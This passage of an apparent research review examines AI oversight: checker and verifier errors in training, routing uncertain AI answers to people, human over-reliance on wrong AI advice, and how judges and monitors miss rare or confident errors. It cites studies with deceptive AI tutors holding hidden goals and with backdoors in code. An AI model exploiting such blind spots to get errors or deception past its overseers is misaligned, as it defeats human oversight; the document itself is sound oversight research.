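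Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. *Rate or Fate?* describes random mistakes, which a model can't learn to trigger. Some real flaws seem nearly as harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that close to half of the undeserved reward from incomplete test suites went to programs with real bugs, but training did not make such programs more common. False rejections also do harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting them raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

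Training on the verdicts of a judge without a critic can reward most errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested how well a model checked its own answers to olympiad mathematics. The model rarely rejected a right answer, but it flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones, so training on its verdicts would have rewarded about nine errors in ten. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that what a training system observes is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that were accepted, and they propose auditing some answers against the truth.

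For training, the number of errors that debate stops the judge from rewarding may matter more than debate's effect on accuracy. Debate reduces the number of rewarded errors by 46% with the larger Qwen pairing, 55% with Gemini and 33% with Claude, and these proportions don't depend on s if W stays the same. If 5% of answers were wrong, the Qwen judge would reward about 17 errors in every 1,000 answers instead of 30, although its accuracy would rise by only 1.5 points. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on these verdicts, so they can't say whether a proposer would learn to repeat the errors that the judge still rewards.

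## Confident errors and the items people can correct: Jain, Xu and colleagues, 2025–2026

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a judge examined every answer. People are too slow and expensive to do that when an AI gives millions of answers, so they need a way to select which ones to check. Confidence-based routing keeps the AI's answer when the AI's own confidence is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise has a person decide.

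People then see a higher share of errors than the AI makes overall, but the only errors they see are those the AI made with low confidence. Confident errors go uncorrected, however skilled the people are or however much help they get. If k is the share of the AI's errors that fall below the confidence threshold, and W is people's accuracy on those errors, the whole system corrects k × W of the AI's errors. With k at 50% and W at 60%, it corrects 30%. An experiment that gives people only the routed items measures W but not k.

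### Wrong without hesitation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and common tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty, like an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. The guesses often look like any other answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the name Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined on a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". A router that sent only hedged answers to people would have caught about a quarter of the errors.

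A system can also measure confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its words or from how much its answers vary, but these measures miss errors too. *HACK* (2025) found that when models got facts wrong that they had learned, between 9% and 43% of the errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. In one setting of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of a Mistral model's errors passed the certainty threshold. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading text in the prompt can make a model both wrong and highly certain, so a router may well let through an error caused by a bad source document.

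### Checking facts with Gemini

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. A fact-checking model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence and took the majority label. The model's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that label.

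The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The majority vote of people working without it was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, a small but statistically significant gain over the model alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

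The model made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people, so k was 47%. Because people never saw the other errors, the combined accuracy would have been only 93.5% even if people had made no mistakes.

A higher threshold would catch more errors, but it would also give people more chances to misjudge sentences the model had right. The model was wrong on only about 8% of the sentences above the 62% threshold. If people judged all of those sentences instead and misjudged more than about 8% of the ones the model had right, they would lower accuracy even if they caught every error. In the data, routing stopped beating the model once the threshold reached about 74%.

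### Evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. One group worked alone, and nine others saw different parts of the model's output. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 routed sentences, both as measured and reweighted to the model's error rate on the full set.

| What people saw | AI right (R) | AI wrong (W) | Total, 39.5% wrong | Reweighted, 12.3% wrong |
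|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 70% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 77% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 81% |
| Always defer to the AI | 100% | 0% | 60.5% | 87.7% |

The 45% comes from the totals. Jain and colleagues report that people who saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on the items the AI got wrong than people working alone. Adding the model's confidence score didn't fix this. R was then 84%, and people still over-relied on the model. A bonus for accurate ratings didn't remove the over-reliance either.

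Evidence alone was the only kind of help that significantly raised total accuracy. About four fifths of its six-point gain came from sentences the AI got right, and the small rise in W could be due to chance. Its advantage was helping people with right answers without making them worse on wrong ones.

Evidence alone works better than showing the reasoning and verdicts when more than about 26% of the AI's verdicts are wrong, and worse when fewer are. This fits another of the study's results, that some other kinds of help did better than evidence on sentences where the model was more confident. But when the error rate is below about 26%, accepting the AI's verdict works about as well as either kind of help, or better.

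One group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't, much like a one-round debate. They did no better or worse than people working alone, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and this group had twice as much to read as any other, so many of them may have ignored the outputs.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when a new set of people rated the routed sentences with the evidence and the researchers pooled their ratings. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unassisted people had improved enough that the evidence made no significant difference. Showing people everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

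### Nine sources and 85 correctable errors

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a much wider range of tasks. They gathered 1,886 items from nine sources, including story questions, graduate-level science, web research and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceptive. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. More than 420 people from Prolific answered the items without seeing the model's answers. The researchers excluded one source from the routing analysis and used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds, leaving 952 for the test.

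| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right (majority vote) | 390 (41.0%) | 85 (8.9%) |
| People wrong | 266 (27.9%) | 211 (22.2%) |

The AI scored 68.9%, people 49.9%, and the best routing method 69.3%. The routing method's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone amounts to four items, far too few to distinguish from chance. A perfect router, which chose the right answer whenever either side had it, would have scored 77.8%.

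The 85 items in the top right cell are the only ones where a person's answer could have corrected the AI. They make up 29% of the AI's errors, so unassisted people had a W of 29%. Xu and colleagues found that their router sent only nine of the 85 to people. Since the net gain was four, the router must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong human ones. The AI's average confidence on the other 76 of the 85 items was 70%.

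Xu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the AI's confidence being distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. This is true of the three deception sources, where confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so no confidence threshold could help. Across all 952 items, however, the published averages imply a confidence of about 79% on right answers and 56% on wrong ones. Confidence was therefore informative, but much of what it indicated was which questions were hard for everyone. It averaged 52% where both the AI and people were wrong, and 65% where only people were right. Routing low-confidence questions to people therefore tends to give them questions they can't answer either.

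Adjusting the confidence scores doesn't solve this. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check.

The deception tasks made up 19% of the test items but accounted for 28 of the 85 correctable errors. In one source of these tasks, an assistant posing as a tutor had a hidden goal. People noticed when it steered the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links. Such patterns suggest routing questions by type instead of by confidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) turned the patterns from this study into written rules for a router and tried them on new tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. On average, the router did no better than the AI alone.

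### Two candidate answers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with items on which its confidence was low. They took the lowest-confidence 10% of items from each source (20% from one source), and 122 of these were in the test set. New participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on the 46 items where the AI was right (43.5% to 60.9%, p = 0.006) and 5.3 points on the 76 where it was wrong (19.3% to 24.6%, p = 0.213). Weighting the two gains by the AI's accuracy recovers the total:

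0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points.

Two thirds of the gain therefore came from items where the AI was already right. If the AI were right on 90% of items and the two gains stayed the same, the total would be

0.9 × 17.4 + 0.1 × 5.3 = 15.7 + 0.5 = 16.2 points.

| Share of wrong AI answers | People alone | People with two candidates | Gain | Always defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.1% | 57.3% | 16.2 points | 90% |
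| 31% | 36.0% | 49.6% | 13.6 points | 69% |
| 62% (as tested) | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 points | 38% |
| 80% | 24.1% | 31.9% | 7.7 points | 20% |

Assistance appears more helpful as the AI's errors become rarer, even though people catch the same fraction of them. At 90% AI accuracy, almost all of the gain comes from people agreeing with the AI when it is right, and they still score 33 points below the AI alone. Assisted people outscore the AI only if it is wrong on more than 61% of items. In the experiment, it was wrong on slightly more than 61% because the researchers had picked the items on which it was least confident.

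The top row probably understates what people would score. R and W come from questions that the AI found hard, and people found them hard too. People's pooled answers were right on 35% of these questions, compared with 50% of the full test set.

The difference between the two gains is also not firmly established, at 12 points, give or take about 14. When the researchers pooled each item's answers by majority vote, the total gain shrank from 9.9 points to 3.3. The evidence on how people behaved is clearer. When the AI's main answer was wrong, they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and were then right in only 22% of cases. Some of those correct answers were the AI's second suggestion, so the measured W includes answers that the AI supplied.

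In another version, the AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered them, and asked people for help only on those where its confidence was below 80%. This repeats the routing problem within each question. In one transcript, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI produced ten sub-questions about gardening, the supposed subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. By majority vote, this method got none of the 17 deception items right.

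### Dropping the questions the AI gets right

Xu and colleagues left SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, out of the routing analysis. GPT-5-mini got 177 of its 180 test items right (98.3%), which left almost nothing for people to correct. Leaving the set out made little difference to what Xu and colleagues could learn about W, because three errors are too few to show much. But it raised the AI's error rate on the test items from 26% to 31%, and the share of items that only people got right from below 8% to 8.9%.

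If researchers drop every source on which the AI does well, s stays high no matter how good the AI becomes. They also exclude the rare mistakes made by an AI that people have good reason to trust.

Shi and colleagues applied such a rule from the start. They accepted a set of questions only if a screening model scored below 70% on it, and the most common reason for rejecting a set was that the model scored too high. For example, they rejected a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. The final collection had 3,957 items from eight sources, and 416 people rated them. Claude Sonnet was wrong on 35% of the items. On 12.7% of all items, it was wrong while unassisted people were right.

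Some of the raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores.

| | Sonnet right (R) | Sonnet wrong (W) | Total, 35% wrong | Reweighted, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 72% |
| People with Sonnet's candidates | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% | 77% |

The candidates lowered accuracy by almost one percentage point in the study, but they would have raised it by five points if only 10% of the AI's answers had been wrong. The effect changes from positive to negative when the share of wrong answers passes 31%. The screening rule kept the share above that level, so the candidates looked slightly harmful when judged by overall accuracy. With easier questions included, they could have looked clearly useful, even though people would still have missed four in five of the AI's errors.

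Sonnet's candidates cut W by 16 points, whereas GPT-5-mini's two suggestions had, if anything, raised it. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues used only low-confidence items. Unassisted people were right on 19% of these when the AI was wrong, so they had few correct answers to lose. The newer comparison, by Shi and colleagues, also has weaknesses. They collected the groups in separate studies without confirmed random assignment. They also sorted items by the answer Sonnet gave when working alone, and on two of the sources Sonnet could search the web when working alone but not when helping people.

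They also tested a router that chooses between Sonnet's answer and the assisted person's. The router kept Sonnet's answer on 60–70% of items, including most of those where assistance had helped people agree with a correct Sonnet answer, so most of the gain on those items disappeared. On items where Sonnet was wrong, the combined system still did 7 points worse with assisted people than with unassisted ones, because fewer assisted people had a correct answer for the router to choose.

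## Experiments that change how often the AI is wrong

Reweighting Jain and colleagues' results from 39.5% wrong answers to 12.3% assumes that people would catch the same proportion of errors when about one sentence in eight is wrong as when about two in five are.

There are two reasons to doubt this. People who see few errors may stop looking for them, because checking takes effort and rarely finds one. They then accept more answers, both right and wrong, so R rises and W falls. People who see many errors may come to distrust the AI and reject right answers along with wrong ones, so R falls and W rises.

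An experiment in which every participant sees wrong answers half the time measures W only at that error rate. It doesn't show what W would be if 10% of the answers were wrong. Several of the best-known recent studies of bad AI advice have this limitation. Other studies vary the share of wrong answers between groups or over time, so they can test whether R and W change with it.

### Rare targets in visual search

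The largest body of controlled evidence comes from experiments in which people search images for a target. Screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 North American women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas laboratory searches traditionally had a target in half or all of the images. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss targets far more often when targets are rare. When people judge AI answers, the targets are the wrong answers, and a miss means accepting one.

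*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets on 40–60% of trials to one with targets on 1–30%. Across this literature, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% just because targets became rarer.

The analysis separates two possible causes of more misses. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence to report one. The criterion moved towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13, p = 0.27).

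People may also pay less attention when the AI is rarely wrong. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that lapses of attention caused most of the misses. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study of 16 people supervising an automated system, did not find that their minds wandered more when the system was more reliable, but with so few people it could easily have missed a difference.

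The effect doesn't always appear. Early laboratory studies with radiologists gave mixed results. In several later experiments on matching faces, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When people sort items into categories without such feedback, the criterion can move the other way, so that they start to see the rare category in borderline cases. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each trial enlarged the shift by about 0.97 standard deviations, and they suggest that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for workplaces where people rarely find out whether they were right.

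This matters for oversight because a judge who supervises a stronger AI usually has no answer key. The average of 1.80 may also be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets on 2–5% of trials, so there is much less evidence about the 10–30% range, where many of the AI error rates in oversight studies lie. The shift was smaller when the two conditions had closer target rates, so reweighting from 50% to 30% is probably safer than reweighting from 50% to 5%.

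### How far a forecast would miss

Suppose a study measures R = 90% and W = 90% when half the answers are wrong, and someone uses it to forecast results for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Simple reweighting leaves both figures at 90%, but the visual search results suggest that W could fall to between 60% and 70%.

If W falls while sensitivity stays the same, R rises. In the standard model, sensitivity equals z(R) + z(W), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. When R and W are both 90%, sensitivity is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. If W falls to 70%, z(W) is 0.52, so z(R) must be 2.04, which makes R 98%.

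| Out of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reweighting (W stays at 90%) | 5 | 95 | 90% |
| W falls to 70% | 15 | 20 | 96.5% |
| W falls to 60% | 20 | 10 | 97% |

The forecast underestimates accuracy by about seven points, while the judge accepts three or four times as many errors as predicted. In this model, even a judge who knew the error rate and cared only about accuracy would miss 45% of the errors, so accepting them isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

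In the human consultancies at New York University, where half the consultants were lying, judges accepted 88% of right answers (R) and rejected 60% of wrong ones (W). Reweighting those rates for 5% lying gives 87% accuracy and 20 accepted lies per 1,000 cases. If the judges knew the new rate and moved their criterion as far as the searchers did, W would drop to between 22% and 31%, and they would accept 35 to 39 lies per 1,000 cases. Their accuracy would still rise to 94% or 95%, though accepting every answer would also score 95%. Consultancy's lead over debate, which scored 84%, would grow from about three points to ten or eleven, even though the judges would catch far fewer lies.

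### Automated advisers with different error rates

Research on automated decision aids offers a closer comparison. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one, based on fuel use, travel time and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The aid's information was accurate on 65% of missions for some people and 90% for others. After each mission, everyone learned whether the aid had been right.

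People with the less reliable aid rejected more of its correct advice, as the distrust explanation predicts. This difference disappeared when the display also showed how the aid had calculated its scores. People could then check the advice itself and had less need to judge it by the aid's record.

The result for wrong advice is less clear. Overall, the two groups did not differ in how often they correctly rejected it. Gegoff and colleagues still warn that people check a reliable aid less, and they found that the more detailed display did not protect against accepting the aid's errors. W was also hard to measure in the more reliable condition because each person saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, or fewer if the aid sometimes recommended the right vehicle for the wrong reasons, which the design allowed.

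Other experiments did find a change in W. Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier study with a simulated swarm of vehicles, in which people accepted more correct advice and more wrong advice from a 90% reliable aid than from a 70% reliable one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people noticed more of a system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand.

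*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* varied an aid's reliability between blocks of trials, and people scored higher in the blocks where it was more reliable. Scores would rise in those blocks even if R and W stayed the same, because there were more right answers to accept, so total accuracy can't show whether R or W changed. Trust depended on how reliable the aid had been at the start, then declined in both groups without following the later changes in reliability.

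Recovery after a change in the AI's error rate is better evidence that people adapt to it. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. Players' results fell sharply and then partly recovered, although the advice stayed bad. A fixed R and W would explain the fall but not the recovery, so the players seem to have adjusted how they used the advice. Only ten trials followed the drop, too few to show where the players would have settled.

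People don't necessarily adjust their trust by the right amount when an aid's reliability changes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, and that its mistakes can reduce their trust disproportionately. It also reports that aids less than about 70–75% reliable may leave people worse off than having no aid.

### When people can see the AI's confidence

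In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to label statements as true or false with the help of an AI that gave the probability that each was true. The probabilities were calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the statements were true. The researchers first measured how accurate people were at each probability the AI displayed. They used these measurements to predict people's accuracy under five arrangements, then tested all five.

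Some arrangements hid the AI's probability or reduced it to one of three levels. Others let the AI decide the statements it was confident about, leaving people to judge the rest, on which it was wrong much more often. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the result. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is the first mechanism, but this had little effect on how well they judged.

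So people's accuracy at a given level of displayed confidence may carry over to a new mix of cases even if the overall W does not. If an AI improves by giving more answers at 95% confidence and fewer at 70%, a researcher could reweight the scores measured at each level. This requires a calibrated AI, and it would not help with the deceptive transcripts in Xu and colleagues' study, where confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The test also measured only total accuracy, so the predictions could have held even if R and W had moved in opposite directions.

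### Wrong advice on purpose

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could see the model's answers, and everyone could say they didn't know.

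When people weren't paid for accuracy, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with the AI. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. The share of "don't know" responses fell in every experiment, in one case from 44% to 3%.

W alone doesn't show all of the damage, because it counts "I don't know" and a wrong answer as the same failure. In the third round of experiments, unpaid participants working alone were right 28% of the time, wrong 40%, and otherwise declined to answer. With the AI, they were right 11% of the time and wrong 87%. Other participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. They asked for advice less often and did somewhat better, but still lost an average of six cents per question with the AI, compared with half a cent without it.

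The AI was wrong on nearly every question, yet unpaid participants in that round asked for its answer on an average of 5.3 of the six. They had no sign that its answers were wrong. Because the AI was so rarely right, the experiment measures W but not R, so its results can't be reweighted to match an ordinary AI. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people would stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree with an AI that is usually right.

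In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Hidden instructions made a chatbot, GPT-4o, give either the correct answer or the tempting one at random, so it was wrong about half the time. People didn't have to use the chatbot, and they opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

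In their third experiment, some people also earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | Alone | AI right (R) | AI wrong (W) | Having the AI hurts if it is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 64% of the time |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 69% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% |

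Pay and feedback raised both R and W. People who used the chat overrode 42% of its wrong answers instead of 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than more distrustful in general. But people working alone improved even more. The last column, calculated with the crossover formula, suggests that motivated people had less to gain from the chatbot and more to lose. That comparison is uncertain because the scores for working alone in the third experiment come from one puzzle per person.

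Every group in the table faced the same error rate, so these differences don't test whether R and W depend on it. But the number of wrong answers each person received varied by chance. In the first experiment, which gave no feedback, confidence fell by only 1.1 points for each additional wrong answer, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). This fits the film study, in which people had no way to learn how often the AI was wrong.

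*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about ten intensive-care patients, with or without an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53–67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

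These percentages are changes in a score that rises with concern for emergency patients and falls with concern for the others, so they can't be converted into R and W. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that participants worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger. Notes pointing to the relevant data did little to prevent this. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had. The study shows how much harm a misleading prediction can do, but not whether nurses would be more or less careful if such predictions were rarer.

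### From short tasks to trained judges

Most of these people were students or online workers who saw between six and 120 cases. Experts may accept wrong advice less often. In Liu's reanalysis, misleading advice lowered laypeople's accuracy on art questions from 51% to 34%, and dermatology professionals' accuracy on skin conditions from 51% to 44%. The tasks differed, so expertise may not explain the smaller drop. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) makes a fairer comparison because its tutors and online workers did the same teaching task. Overall, the tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the AI explained its reasoning in text, as it does in most oversight protocols.

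Training seems to offer less protection against the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways researchers tried to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short runs of frequent targets with feedback. It also produced more false alarms, so in oversight terms it raised W but lowered R.

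AI judges may respond to rare errors differently from people. A model that starts each case with no memory of earlier ones can't grow bored or learn from experience that the adviser is usually right. Its R and W should therefore stay the same if the share of wrong answers changes but the cases of each kind and the judge's instructions don't. But training can also fit a judge model to a particular error rate, as it did when Arnesen and colleagues tuned theirs for consultants who were wrong half the time. Retraining that judge for a more reliable adviser would probably raise R and lower W, much as experience does in people.

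## What an oversight study should report about its cases

A reader can recompute a study's result for another share of wrong answers only if the study reports R, W and the kind of errors the judges faced. Studies often don't report all of these. Bowman et al. published only overall scores for their human-AI pairs, while Khan et al. and Kenton et al. plotted R and W without printing the values.

Scalable oversight experiments appear to have no reporting standard. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review that looked for standards in eleven kinds of research, found none for language-model evaluation in general either. The checklists that conferences ask authors to fill in leave a lot out. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compared the checklists of two large AI conferences, ACL and NeurIPS, with 22 known problems in evaluation. ACL's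 covered eight and NeurIPS's covered six. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes several broader guidelines, such as REFORMS, a 32-item list for science that uses machine learning.

The closest thing to a standard is probably the seven-point checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which is for studies in which an AI judge grades another model's answers. The checklist includes reporting the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, with confidence intervals, and checking that these figures hold for each model graded.

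In Fiedler's data, a judge's R and W often differed between the models it judged. On biology questions, one judge's R and W added up to 109 points for answers by Gemma 3 and 138 points for those by Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was about five points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared R and W widened that gap to 33 points. So a W measured on one AI's errors can be badly wrong for another's, even with the same judge and subject.

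### Borrowing from medical tests

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. In a study of a diagnostic test, a more reliable method establishes which patients have the disease. If we treat a wrong AI answer as the disease and the judge's rejection of an answer as a positive result, W corresponds to the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects), R to its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and s to the prevalence of the disease.

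*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should include. Many would suit an oversight study with little change. Researchers should report how they found their patients and whom they excluded, with a flow diagram. They should also describe how severe the disease was among those who had it, include a table of test results against true diagnoses, give confidence intervals and explain how they chose the sample size. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the list to tests that use AI, with 18 new or modified items.

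Studies that follow STARD report severity because sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients tested. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) trace this mainly to borderline cases. Many diseases are a matter of degree, like diabetes, which doctors diagnose when blood sugar passes a threshold. An imperfect measurement mostly misclassifies people near the threshold, so a test looks better in a study that has few of them. Ransohoff and Feinstein first described this effect, called spectrum bias, in 1978.

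Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. In one study, which compared infected hospital patients with people from an orthopaedic clinic, the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In another, on the general population, the figures were 72% and 92%. About 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection. At that prevalence, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the first study's figures, and a 50% chance according to the second's. A doctor who relied on the first study would greatly overestimate the chance of infection despite using the correct prevalence, because the infected and uninfected people in that study were easier to tell apart than the doctor's own patients.

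Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect directly in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They ran several antibody tests on 856 blood samples from a population survey, then recalculated the results without the 241 samples that had borderline antibody levels. One test's sensitivity rose from 85% to 96% and another's from 89% to 98%, while their specificity hardly changed.

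Oversight researchers may do something similar when they clean their data. Khan and colleagues, for example, dropped questions that careful readers disagreed on. This makes the answer key trustworthy, but it probably also removes some of the wrong answers that are hardest to catch.

Spectrum and prevalence also tend to change together. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed sensitivity or specificity varying with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence. If R followed the same pattern, a study with 50% wrong answers would understate what R would be with 10% wrong answers by 4 to 20 percentage points.

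### One number or two

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose AI judges by balanced accuracy, the plain average of R and W. One of their examples compares two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contain one. The results below count violations as the wrong answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Accept everything |
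|---|---|---|---|
| R | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| W | 76% | 57% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy, 8.3% wrong | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |

Judge B scores higher than judge A on overall accuracy, and a judge who accepts everything scores higher still. Judge A scores higher than judge B on balanced accuracy. On macro-F1, the measure that Elasky and colleagues used, judge B again scores higher than judge A here.

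Collot and colleagues want judges that can tell which of two models misbehaves more often. The difference measured with a judge equals the true difference multiplied by R + W − 1, with R and W as fractions. For judge A this factor is 0.61, so a true gap of ten points is measured as about six. Balanced accuracy puts judges in the same order as this factor does. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for overall accuracy.

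For other purposes, balanced accuracy assumes that half the answers are wrong. It equals the overall accuracy a judge would have in that case, so the consultancy scores of Khan and colleagues are already balanced accuracies. The formula doesn't contain s, but the score still changes with s if R or W does.

A reader choosing between two judges needs to see both R and W, because one judge may do better on R and the other on W. Judge A catches 19 more of every 100 violations than judge B, but judge B wrongly flags seven fewer of every 100 acceptable responses. Collot and colleagues prefer a single number because the pair can give a split result like this.

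A graph of overall accuracy against s makes this easy to see. Each judge's line runs from R at the left edge, where no answers are wrong, to W at the right edge, where all of them are. The lines for A and B cross at 27%. A third line shows the accuracy of accepting every answer. B does better than that when more than 12% of answers are wrong, and A when more than 16% are. The graph should also mark the share at which the researchers measured R and W, because the rest of each line is a forecast.

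### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on s. Their measure is how much better an AI does under a protocol when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

To calculate their agent score difference, researchers run the protocol twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the right answer, and they record the probability that the judge gives to that answer, p_right. In the other run the AI argues for the wrong answer, and they record the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer, p_wrong. Then

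agent score difference = log p_right − log p_wrong.

If the judge believes the truthful AI with 80% probability and the lying AI with 60%, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 100%. A positive score means that an AI gets more approval from the judge by telling the truth than by lying.

The agent score difference works well for OpenTrust, the mock protocol in which the judge always believes the AI. OpenTrust can have high judge accuracy, but its agent score difference is zero because the judge would believe the AI just as much if it lied.

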